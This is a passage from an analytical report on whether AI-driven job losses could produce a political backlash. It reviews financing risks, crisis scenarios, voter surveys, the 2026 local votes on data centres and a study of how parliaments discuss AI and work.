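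Federle and colleagues also tested whether growth calms voters. Each point of growth above the forecast was associated with a fall of about a quarter of a point in the radical vote. Where real wages lagged, the fall was about a third of a point, which seems to contradict Hall's picture of voters enraged by a boom they do not share. But both results are only marginally significant. In the past, an extra point of growth also raised real wages by half a point to a point, and the gain lasted for years. Jobless prosperity would break this link between growth and wages, and the calming effect might disappear as a result.

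### If AI investment crashed

The difference between AI and a financial crisis would shrink if AI caused one, for example by disappointing investors after companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that AI-related bonds issued by the largest cloud-computing companies will exceed $305 billion this year, more than double last year's figure. The companies' total debts and commitments exceed $4 trillion. Companies listed on America's Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November before prices partly recovered.

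Some AI financing is circular. For example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company, which uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. The ECB warns that such deals make it hard to judge real demand. Wray (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Levy Economics Institute, that the fragile financing looks more like the run-up to 2008 than the dot-com boom of the 1990s.

Funke and colleagues do not count a stock-market crash as a banking crisis, and the dot-com crash did not bring down the banking system. The ECB says that euro-area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets. A crash could therefore lead to a banking crisis only indirectly, through the banks' strong links with funds and other non-bank lenders.

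The political effect of such a crash is hard to predict. If investors sold because AI worked worse than they had hoped, companies would presumably replace fewer workers with it. But employers have tended to automate routine jobs during recessions, and they could keep using the AI systems that already worked. Wray reports that the AI boom accounted for 40% of American growth in the first half of 2025, so a crash would also remove much of the prosperity that would otherwise accompany AI job losses.

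### If white-collar workers defaulted

In Citrini's scenario, AI causes a crisis by succeeding. The firm published it in February 2026 as a memo dated June 2028, with unemployment at 10.2% and share prices down 38% from their peak. Citrini called the memo a scenario, not a prediction, but share prices fell the week it came out.

The story begins with software companies, whose customers can use AI to build their own programs or demand large discounts. Customers that cut 15% of their staff also cancel 15% of their software licences. The software companies respond by laying off staff and buying more AI. Firms in other industries do the same, and the savings from each round of layoffs pay for the AI used in the next. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and as more people like her start driving, other drivers' pay falls.

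Spending falls a few months later, once the dismissed workers have used up their savings. The fall is large because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending. In Citrini's calculation, a 2% drop in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by 3–4%.

The losses then reach lenders. Private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks, had grown to more than $2.5 trillion, and much of it had gone to software companies that can no longer repay. The system looks safe because depositors cannot run on these funds, but life insurers hold many of the loans, and regulators force the insurers to raise capital or sell when nobody wants to buy. Finally, doubts spread to the $13 trillion mortgage market. These borrowers had excellent credit records and the loans were sound when the banks made them, but the salaries that were supposed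 to repay them are gone.

The scenario's politics resemble those of 2008, with AI companies in place of banks. Demonstrators from an "Occupy Silicon Valley" movement blockade the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks while Congress argues about a tax on AI.

Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), criticised "Ghost GDP", Citrini's term for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Every dollar of output is somebody's income, so if labour's share falls from 56% to 46%, as in the scenario, the other ten points go to owners of capital, who spend or invest them. Josh Barro argued similarly in the newsletter Very Serious that when a delivery app loses its profits to competition, the money goes to customers, drivers and restaurants.

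Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, doubted that AI would replace office workers so quickly. It noted that daily use of AI at work was stable and that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. It also argued that widespread replacement would take far more computing power, and that rising demand would push up the price of that power until people were cheaper for some tasks. The firm concluded that a lasting collapse in demand would require, at the same time, rapid adoption, near-total replacement of labour, negligible new investment, unlimited computing power and no government response.

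The accounting objection rules out an economy that booms while all its customers disappear. It is weaker against the rest of the scenario, in which output falls from 2027, because national accounts also balance in a depression. If income moves to people who save more of it, and firms see no reason to invest the savings, output can shrink until saving equals investment. A central bank would normally cut interest rates to prevent this. Citrini replies that low interest rates cannot restore the value of human work, but that explains low wages better than it explains a lack of spending.

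*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a more careful version of the spiral mathematically. A firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings in wages, but every firm in the market loses sales when those workers spend less. If ten equal firms share the market, each bears only about a tenth of the lost demand that its own layoffs cause. All ten therefore automate more than is good for them collectively, even if they foresee the result. But the basic version of the model assumes that the owners spend nothing on the firms' products, and Albrecht's objection is that owners do spend.

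Albrecht also expects people to find work even if AI becomes better than them at everything. Suppose AI is 100 times as good as people at coding and ten times as good at caring for patients. In the time AI takes to do a person's hour of care, it could do ten person-hours of coding. A person who provides that hour of care gives up only one hour of coding, so people keep a comparative advantage in care. Albrecht concedes that wages in such work may fall. This matters for a political forecast because the inflation record suggests that falling real pay changes how people vote even when they have jobs.

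The Rajans think the outcome depends on competition between AI companies. If a few companies dominate, they can charge high prices and keep the gains. If many companies sell similar systems, prices stay low, the firms that use AI can expand, and cheaper goods make workers' savings go further. They think the competitive outcome is more likely on current trends.

American households could also absorb a shock better than Citrini implies. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report, reports that household debt is below its historical median relative to the size of the economy, and that most homeowners have substantial equity in their homes. Owners with that much equity who lose their jobs can usually sell the house instead of defaulting. This protection would weaken if many people in a city lost their jobs at once and house prices fell, as Citrini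 imagines happening in San Francisco and Seattle.

Mass defaults look unlikely without a very fast loss of well-paid jobs. If they happened, the politics would closely resemble that of past banking crises. Governments would have to choose between rescuing lenders and helping borrowers, as Hungary's did, while lower tax receipts pushed them towards austerity. Displaced workers would still be without their old jobs after the lenders recovered, so estimates from past crises would more likely understate the backlash than exaggerate it.

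## Who would lose work to AI, and whom would they blame?

Robots and Chinese imports mostly displaced factory workers, and job losses were heaviest in particular industrial regions. AI does office work better than factory work. The people most exposed to it now include programmers, clerks and customer-service staff, who are more likely than those factory workers to be young, live in cities and have degrees. How they would vote after losing their work is uncertain, because the two most relevant surveys disagree on whether people who expect to be replaced favour the populist right. They might not blame AI, since people harmed by automation in the past often blamed trade and immigration.

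### Who is exposed

Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on how people use its AI model, Claude. According to Hall's essay in Free Systems, the index ranks computer programmers, customer-service representatives and data-entry clerks as the most exposed occupations. Cooks, mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders have almost no exposure.

Five American states account for about half of all use of Claude but only 38% of the working-age population, so the average working-age person there uses Claude about 1.6 times as much as one elsewhere. Hall calls this concentration striking, but it seems mild beside the gap between a textile town and a food-processing town during the China shock. Heavy use also doesn't necessarily mean job losses, since the places that use AI most may be gaining from it.

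Some people in the industry already describe the losers in party terms. Alex Karp, head of the data-analysis company Palantir, said that AI "disrupts humanities-trained, largely Democratic voters" and gives more economic power to working-class men with vocational training. Anthropic's ranking only partly supports this, because programmers usually have degrees but call-centre workers and data-entry clerks often do not. The term "white-collar" therefore covers people with quite different politics.

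Workers' expectations fit the ranking. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. The polling organisation More in Common ran it with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. Among white-collar workers, 40% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Workers aged 41 or under were also more likely than older ones to expect this. The Indian respondents were mostly urban graduates, so their answers are weak evidence about Indian workers in general.

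However, the most exposed jobs may not disappear first. The economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, whom Hall cites, argue that a job is a bundle of tasks, and that a job with many tasks is harder to automate completely. Suppose an analyst's job has ten tasks and AI has an 80% chance of mastering each one, while a simpler job has two tasks with a 60% chance each. If the chances are independent, AI has an 11% chance of mastering the analyst's whole job and a 36% chance of mastering the simpler one, so the simpler job is more likely to vanish even though it is less exposed. If Imas and Shukla are right, the first people displaced could look much like the people who lost out to earlier technologies.

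### How do people who expect replacement vote?

Educated workers have mostly gained from new technology and voted for mainstream parties. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) tests whether their voting changes when they feel replaceable. It uses an OECD survey of 27 countries and analyses 23,420 people who were working or wanted to work. The survey asked them how likely they thought it was that a robot, software, an algorithm or AI would replace their job within five years, and which party they would vote for.

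About a third of both graduates and non-graduates thought replacement was likely. The interviews ended just before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so graduates were worried about automation before they had seen what chatbots could do.

Graduates who felt vulnerable were about 3 percentage points more likely than other graduates to support the populist right. They were also about 2 points less likely to support the left, though this was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Support for green, conservative and liberal parties barely differed. Knotz compared people within the same country and controlled for income, age, industry and other characteristics. Knotz counts the American Republicans as populist right, but the results held when they were left out or counted differently.

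A 3-point gap among a third of graduates adds only about one point to the populist right's share of the graduate vote. The gap is also a correlation from a single survey, so some people may have felt vulnerable because they already had a gloomy, anti-establishment outlook.

Knotz also found that graduates who felt vulnerable were more in favour of compensation, such as higher unemployment benefits, a basic income or a tax on robots, and less in favour of spending on education and retraining. People who wanted more compensation were slightly less likely to support the populist right, so this preference cannot explain the gap in support. Doubts about training explain only a little of it. Knotz suspects that feeling threatened makes people more authoritarian, but the survey did not measure this.

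In Jacobs's newer survey, by contrast, people who thought AI would replace their job were no more likely than others to intend to vote for a right-wing or populist party. White-collar and manual workers did not differ reliably in this respect. However, the estimates are imprecise, and for most groups of workers they do not rule out an effect of the size Knotz found.

Jacobs asked about economic issues only in Britain. There, white-collar workers who thought they were more likely to be replaced held more left-wing views on redistribution and corporate power. Each standard deviation increase in perceived likelihood went with a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations to the left. Manual and service workers showed no such pattern.

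Workers who expect AI to replace them are not necessarily angry about it. Among workers who thought AI would replace their own job, about half of those who valued their work mainly for its purpose, company or status expected AI to have a positive effect on the number of jobs in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for the money. Jacobs therefore also looked at people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, and found that they were more likely to say the system was rigged in favour of the rich and powerful. Among people who worked mainly for purpose, each standard deviation increase in expected harm was associated with about 18% lower odds of intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party, which doesn't fit the idea that AI anxiety pushes people to the right.

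The two surveys differ in date, countries, questions and the parties they count, so neither refutes the other. The right is also in government in the United States in 2026, and discontented voters tend to punish whoever is in office. *It's the robots, stupid?*, a study of 20 European countries between 2012 and 2018, found that workers at high risk of automation were more likely to vote against the government. The link was weaker among people with permanent contracts, a legal say in how their firm was run, or higher education.

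### Would education still protect them?

*Automation risks versus skill requirements* casts doubt on the link between automation risk and voting. Using the European Social Survey, it finds that people in more skilled occupations are less likely to vote for the radical right and less supportive of redistribution. Once the analysis accounts for skill, the apparent effects of automation risk generally disappear. Some studies that find an effect of automation may therefore be measuring the politics of low-skilled workers.

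The implications for AI depend on why skilled people are less drawn to the far right. University may give people liberal values that they keep after losing their careers, in which case displaced graduates would be slow to turn to the far right. Skilled people may also vote for moderate parties because they expect to do well. The study finds that they expect fewer money problems and are more optimistic about where society is heading. AI could destroy that optimism and make them more likely to support the far right.

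Displaced professionals might also become left-wing populists. In *Not the AI Revolution You Are Looking For* (2026), the American advisory firm Baron Public Affairs predicts that writers, artists, academics and journalists who lose income and prestige will become radical, because they care about status and know how to organise. The firm imagines two outcomes. In one, Republicans remain the party of the working class while Democrats champion humiliated graduates. In the other, which would require faster and wider job losses, a party with an anti-AI programme unites workers and graduates in a "hillbilly-hipster" coalition, much as Roosevelt united Southern whites with big-city intellectuals and unions.

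The firm offers little evidence for either. It notes that 16 American occupational categories shrank between 2022 and 2024, and that five of them had a plausible connection with AI, three of which were creative or close to it. An economist it commissioned estimates that the five categories had 321,000 to 421,000 fewer jobs than they should have had. But other causes could explain a shortfall in so few categories over two years.

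### Losing ground without losing the job

People can become radical before they lose their jobs. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) used surveys that followed the same people over time in Germany, Switzerland and Britain, and concluded that support for the populist right comes from a feeling of slipping down the social order rather than from impoverishment. People who lost their jobs tended to respond with economic demands instead.

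Few routine workers become unemployed, according to an article on the LSE blogs. Routine jobs disappear mostly because employers don't replace workers who leave. The remaining workers often have permanent contracts and tolerable pay, but they fall behind other professions. They are also numerous and able to take part in politics. *Who is left behind?* similarly distinguishes losing income from losing rank in the income distribution, and concludes that losing rank drives support for the populist radical right.

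The decline in junior hiring fits this pattern for people already in exposed occupations, who would keep their jobs while their profession shrank. Young people who never got in would be in a different position. *Disappointed Expectations* (Kurer and van Staalduinen, 2022) defines "status discordance" as the gap between the status people expected as children and the status they reach as adults. Someone who trained as a lawyer and ends up waiting tables has a large gap, even though they were never laid off.

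If status or purpose matters as much as pay, compensation may not prevent a backlash. Jacobs expresses this in a formula for the smallest guaranteed income that would persuade someone to give up a job:

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

M is the person's salary, N_W is everything they value about the job besides money, N_NW is the non-monetary value of life without the job, and α is how much an extra unit of income matters to them. Someone who works only for the money needs T* = M, while someone who loves the job needs more.

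In the survey, about three-quarters of workers said they would quit for a guaranteed income equal to their full salary, and many would do so for less. One in five would refuse even 120% of their salary. Refusal was more common among people who worked mainly for purpose (23%) than among those who worked mainly for money (14%). These answers to a hypothetical question suggest that money would make up for much of the loss of a job for most people. But the question was about quitting by choice, and people may feel worse if their employer decides that software can do their work.

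Jacobs also tested whether people who valued their job for more than money reacted more strongly to AI. When they expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, their views of its effect on national politics worsened slightly more than those of people who worked mainly for the money (slopes of 0.48 to 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.41). The comparison is weak because respondents rated harm to jobs and harm to politics on the same scale in the same set of questions, and a gloomy person would probably give gloomy answers to both.

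### Voters who still have jobs

In 1973 the economist George Stigler observed that downturns change the votes of many more people than they directly hurt. One explanation, from *Mecro-Economic Voting* (Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg, 2014), is that voters do not know exactly how the national economy is doing, so they infer it from people like themselves. If several colleagues or friends lose their jobs, they conclude that unemployment is high and vote accordingly, even if their own jobs are safe.

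This would explain why voters' opinions of the national economy correlate with how they vote but their personal fortunes do not, an old puzzle that the three researchers describe in Good Authority's *Sociotropic voting and the media* (2010). To test the theory, they asked people to estimate the unemployment rate. The estimates varied with the economic conditions of people similar to the respondent and correlated with vote choice. Unemployment in a person's state also correlated with views of the national economy and with support for the president.

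If AI displaced 2% of workers at random and everyone knew 20 workers well, about a third of people would know at least one who had lost work. In practice, people tend to know others in their own occupation, so fewer people would know anyone displaced, but those who did would know several. Family ties also connect people in different occupations. Hall gives the example of Republican voters whose own jobs are secure but whose adult children cannot find a first job.

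The survey evidence may be misleading. According to a paper quoted in a 2025 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Update on effects of economy on political attitudes and behavior*, people mostly choose a party first and then describe the economy to match. On this view, differences between individuals' answers are mainly party bias and noise, and researchers should study whole electorates instead. The link between state unemployment and presidential support is less open to this criticism, because voters' party loyalties do not determine the unemployment rate.

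### Whom people blame when machines take jobs

People who lose out to machines often direct their anger elsewhere. In a large American election survey from 2016, the political scientist Nicole Wu found that workers in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and favour limits on immigration, even after she controlled for the usual explanations of those attitudes. She argues that people blame foreigners and immigrants for losses that technology causes. Her evidence is a correlation, but such misplaced blame would help explain why robots raised support for the radical right in Europe, where those parties campaigned mainly against immigration.

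Politicians can influence whom people blame. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment with the threatened factory, participants could choose between no government action, financial help for the workers, and trade protection. Hillary Clinton supporters who read that the jobs were moving abroad became as protectionist as Trump supporters who had read no such story.

If the same holds for AI, voters who blame foreign rivals may ask for trade barriers, while those who blame their employers may ask for compensation, as participants did when the story blamed bad management. The experiment can't show how many people would want to restrict the machines themselves, because participants were not given that choice. Beatrice Magistro and colleagues argue that attitudes to AI and to globalisation have common roots. If so, parties that already campaign against globalisation could more easily campaign against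 AI too.

### Is AI visible enough to blame?

AI is much more visible than industrial robots, which few people outside factories encounter. Two-thirds of British adults have used an AI chatbot, according to Jacobs. An office worker can watch the software write a report that used to take a morning. Wu's theory depends on people misunderstanding what caused their troubles, but Jacobs finds that workers in the occupations researchers consider most exposed to AI are the most likely to expect AI to replace them. This is some evidence that fewer people would blame the wrong cause this time.

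Gradual displacement would be harder to trace to AI, because a graduate who keeps getting rejected cannot tell whether AI now does the junior work or employers have stopped hiring for some other reason. Even when the cause is clear, workers may be angrier with the employer who decided to replace them than with the company that made the software. Hall therefore thinks a real backlash needs both higher unemployment and a clear public story that AI is to blame.

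People could also blame AI for losses it did not cause. Hall notes that recent American graduates used to have a lower unemployment rate than workers in general, but their rate rose above the general one in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The cause was probably the growing number of graduates. But graduates looking for work in 2026 hear executives predict the end of junior office jobs and see companies name AI when they announce job cuts. AI may seem the obvious explanation, so a backlash could begin before AI has displaced many people.

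## Has a backlash against AI begun?

On 3 November 2026, the day of the American midterm elections, voters in 41 local contests decided whether to restrict data centres. The side opposing development won 40 of them, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). This suggests that a backlash against data centres has begun. But AI has not yet displaced many people, and most of the reasons voters gave had little to do with jobs, so a backlash against job losses seems to have barely started.

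Anxiety about AI, its salience to voters and a political backlash each need separate evidence. People can tell pollsters that AI worries them without caring enough to vote on it, and they can care a great deal without anyone organising demands on their behalf.

### More people fear for jobs

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The share has hardly changed since and was again 52% in June 2026, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026).

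Fears about jobs have kept rising while this general concern has levelled off. *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey* (Cross, 2026) reports that 73% of Americans under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024. They are now about as pessimistic as people aged 30 to 64. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers of all ages worry that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier.

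Far fewer expect to lose their own job soon. In most rounds of a Gallup survey between 2023 and early 2026, 3% to 4% of workers thought it very likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years. The surveys' questions differ in wording and time span, but the gap suggests people fear more for the country's jobs than for their own. That wider fear could still matter politically, because the studies of import competition found that voters respond to what happens to their community as well as to themselves.

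Unease about AI also goes well beyond jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of Americans held that view. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The pessimism about jobs is not limited to the United States either. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) found it in a survey of 37 countries.

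### Few people vote on AI

How much AI seems to matter to voters depends on how pollsters ask. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults in October, in which people could name several issues as among the most important to their vote. Of these adults, 35% named AI, compared with 85% who named the economy, 84% the cost of living and 64% the war with Iran. In a Gallup survey the same month, 30% of registered voters called the construction of data centres extremely important to their vote for Congress.

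When people have to pick a single issue, few pick AI. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts what Congress's top priority should be, and 1% chose AI. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, and AI came last, also at 1%, according to Mills. In July, Pew Research Center asked an open question about the issues people wanted candidates to discuss, and AI was not among the answers that at least 4% gave.

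Both kinds of result can be right. Perhaps a third of voters consider AI one of many issues that matter, but hardly anyone chooses a candidate because of it. The two 1% figures, from May and November, don't show AI becoming more decisive as the election approached, though the polls used different samples and questions.

Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue for voters in November either. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living.

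### What happened in November

Ohio had 21 of the 41 contests. According to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them outright. Illinois had seven contests, some of them only advisory. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

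Earlier polls make such a lopsided result less surprising. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that in May seven in ten Americans already opposed building an AI data centre in their area, with 48% of Americans strongly opposed. In September, Quinnipiac found 72% against and 21% in favour. If opinion is similar in most towns, opponents should win nearly every contest. The votes therefore turned an existing opinion into local law, and they don't show that opinion had hardened.

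The 41 places were not a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where someone has organised a campaign. But opposition extends well beyond them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own community.

Data centres also featured in bigger races. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans all campaigned for tough limits on data centres. According to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), Democrats won control of Congress, while well-funded groups that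 wanted faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

These wins are weak evidence that AI moved votes, because Democrats had other advantages. President Trump's approval rating was 32% in a September poll, and voters were unhappy about prices, health care and the Iran war. Democrats would probably have gained seats even if data centres had not been an issue.

*Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) describes a poll in which Democrats led Republicans by 21 points on the issue among voters in battleground areas. The poll may be unreliable because the advocacy group Climate Power paid for it, and even a real lead on an issue doesn't mean that the issue changed anyone's vote. On AI policy more broadly, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center in July that they agreed with neither party.

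### Jobs or electricity bills?

Voters' stated reasons were mostly local. Trapnell lists data centers' demand for water and electricity, the land they occupy, noise from their cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local grids. Mahoney describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions electricity costs, land use and local control, along with the economic impact of AI, which could include jobs.

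*AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reports that utility bills have risen by up to 267% over five years in some areas, and that the environmental activist Erin Brockovich has collected nearly 4,000 complaints about data centres.

It is also doubtful that most people were voting about jobs, because a data-centre ban in Piqua does not protect the job of an office clerk there, whose employer can buy the same software from a company that runs it in another state. If anything, a ban leaves the town with fewer jobs, since data centres bring construction work, and their supporters campaign on that. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, whom Hall cites, thinks the opposition has more to do with ordinary resistance to local building than with AI.

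However, voters' stated reasons may understate their fear of losing work. People who fear being replaced have no vote on what software their employer buys, but they may have one on a data centre, which is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can refuse. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, says that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address".

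Two speakers at a Newsweek event after the election described a more general anger. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily linked the mood to an old distrust of technology companies, which AI executives' own warnings about job losses had made worse. If Persily is right, fear for jobs adds to an anger that people express by complaining about their electricity bills. Researchers could test this by checking whether people who expect to lose work to AI are more likely than their neighbours to vote against data centres.

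Trade unions have made the clearest organised demands about jobs. Garekar reports that the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, wants guarantees that employers will not use AI to cut staff or pay, and a ban on automating decisions to hire, fire or discipline people. Members of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, won an arbitration case that forced the owner of Politico to shut down two AI tools in May 2026. The tools had published error-strewn reports without an editor's review, so the case was about the quality of the work as well as jobs. Unions represent only a small part of the office workforce that AI threatens, which limits how far these demands can spread.

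### Violence and sabotage

There has been some violence, but little of it clearly concerns jobs. Wilkins reports in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis* that a 20-year-old man firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Wilkins describes the attacker only as angry, which is too little to connect the attack to lost work. Wilkins also reports that a surprising number of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI. This is closer to the machine-breaking of the nineteenth century, though workers who admit to sabotage in a survey may mean anything from damaging a system to quietly refusing to use it.

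Police in the Philadelphia area have also warned that extremist groups could target data centres. The political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues that AI is creating conditions that have preceded political violence. He expects the targets to shift as companies protect their executives, and attackers might turn to researchers on open campuses, electricity substations, or the local officials who approved a data centre. The grievances he lists are mainly about decisions imposed on people without their consent, such as data centres in small towns, corporate surveillance and public subsidies. None of these depends on mass unemployment, so this kind of violence could grow even if AI displaced few workers.

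### What politicians say about AI and work

Votes and attacks show what some citizens want, but a backlash also needs politicians to take up the cause. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examines how often they do, using 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments, mostly lower houses, between January 2023 and April 2026.

The researchers first searched the speeches for words related to AI and automation in each parliament's languages, which produced 19,411 candidates. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then identified 5,317 that connected the technology with work. For each of these, the model recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker proposed. The model had no information about the speaker's party family. On 538 speeches that one of the researchers had also labelled by hand, the model and the researcher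 agreed 97.8% of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. On a separate set of 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, agreement with a second person was 85.8%.

Speeches about AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. Over the same period, the share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. The share of all speeches that dealt with both AI and work therefore tripled, but only from about 0.2% to about 0.6%.

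When speakers proposed a response, it was usually to speed AI up:

| Response | Examples | Share of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement | public investment, help for firms that adopt AI | 55.2% |
| Restriction | limits on surveillance, rights over automated decisions, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | reskilling, teaching people to use AI | 20.6% |
| Compensation | unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter hours | 2.3% |

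Chueri and Törnberg expected compensation to be less prominent than enablement or restriction, but it was almost absent, with about 125 mentions in all. They suggest that too few people have lost work to AI so far to form a group that demands compensation. The method may also undercount it, since a speech calling for higher unemployment benefits would not count unless it mentioned AI or automation.

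The figure for restriction overstates concern about jobs. When the researchers sorted these proposals by topic, the largest group (36.1%) dealt with copyright, the media and creative work, and 27.2% dealt with protecting workers from displacement. Proposals to protect workers were therefore only about 6% of all the responses speakers offered.

Parties discussed AI and work about equally often but differed widely in what they said about it. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work, while 80% to 86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. Social democrats were evenly divided, though they proposed enablement more often than restriction. Restriction was the most common response only on the radical left, and the greens proposed it about as often as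 enablement. Governing parties were more favourable to AI than opposition parties of the same family.

The radical right's position is surprising, because workers exposed to robots have been more likely than others to vote for these parties. Chueri and Törnberg think AI fits easily with what the radical right already says about national strength and falling behind other countries, while rules that protect workers from employers do not. On present evidence, a voter who blames AI for a lost job will find more support on the radical left.

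The radical left would not necessarily gain the votes, though, because radical-right parties could benefit from AI job losses without campaigning on them, as they seem to have done with robots. The study also covers only what politicians say in debates, not the laws they pass. Chueri and Törnberg warn that visible job losses could quickly change party positions and might persuade the radical right to take up the issue.

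### Sanders and Bannon on one platform

In the United States, some of the populist right has already turned against AI. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, gave the main speeches at a Washington conference held to demand a stop to AI. *The rise of AI populism* (2026), a Mining Journal column by the former labour secretary Robert Reich, reports that both men spoke of the risks to jobs and human survival and attacked the industry's wealthy owners. Reich argues that until recently Republicans directed populist anger at immigrants and other minorities, while most Democrats directed it at Trump, so that neither party offended its rich donors. He thinks AI may be changing this.

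The 33-parliament study would not have picked up this alliance, because its data stop in April, before the autumn conference, and come mainly from lower houses. Sanders is a senator, and Bannon holds no elected office. The study places the United States among the countries whose speakers lean most strongly towards seeing AI as an opportunity, but that finding describes what most representatives were saying in the spring.

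The event resembles the "hillbilly-hipster" coalition that Baron Public Affairs imagined, but speaking at the same event does not make Sanders and Bannon a coalition. They agree about whom to blame, but to pass laws together they would also have to agree on what to do for people who lose their jobs.

### Was Hall wrong?

In May 2026, Hall judged in Free Systems that the real backlash, which he defines as negative feeling combined with concrete demands for punitive policies, had not started. At the time, AI was not among the 20 issues Americans considered most important, state bills on AI and work were modest, and the parties disagreed about what to do. Hall thought a real backlash would require unemployment to rise by at least two percentage points, along with a clear story that AI was to blame.

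The November results seriously challenge this. Banning an industry's buildings is a concrete and punitive demand, and voters supported it almost everywhere they had the chance. AI companies also became a national target. Mills reports that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, people ranked AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the Democratic senator Ed Markey's remark that technology bosses would have to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for all the subpoenas. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) describes the whole election as a revolt against a technology oligarchy. On this view, the low salience of AI matters little, because an industry can lose its permits and political allies without being voters' main concern.

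Hall's judgement still holds if the question is about jobs. Cameron reports that Goldman Sachs economists expect a form of full employment to persist through 2027, which suggests that the rise in unemployment Hall had in mind is still far off. Few voters said AI had decided their vote. The successful campaigns were about bills, water and land. Hall had already noted the calls for a halt to data centres in May, and treated them as one facet of AI politics. It is also unclear how much the votes will slow the industry. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan whom Cameron quotes, wrote that "the AI buildout was on the ballot this year, and it lost", but added that earlier efforts to slow construction had been temporary or had struggled to advance.

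Hall's view is better supported on jobs, while the opposing view is better supported on AI as a whole. A forecaster should therefore not treat the 40 defeats as the start of a backlash to job losses, since voters would probably have opposed data centres even if AI threatened nobody's work. Still, a backlash to job losses could form faster than the one after 2008 did, because campaigners have already built local organisations and named the companies, and candidates have learned that attacking those companies does no obvious harm to their campaigns.

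The votes may also affect who would gain from a backlash. Hungary's far right won over indebted families partly because the main parties had offered them nothing. In the United States, a major party has already taken up opposition to data centres and could extend it to AI job losses. In most of the 33 parliaments, the mainstream parties, including many social democrats, are still promoting AI adoption, which leaves more room for an outsider.

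## How large could the shift be, and how soon?

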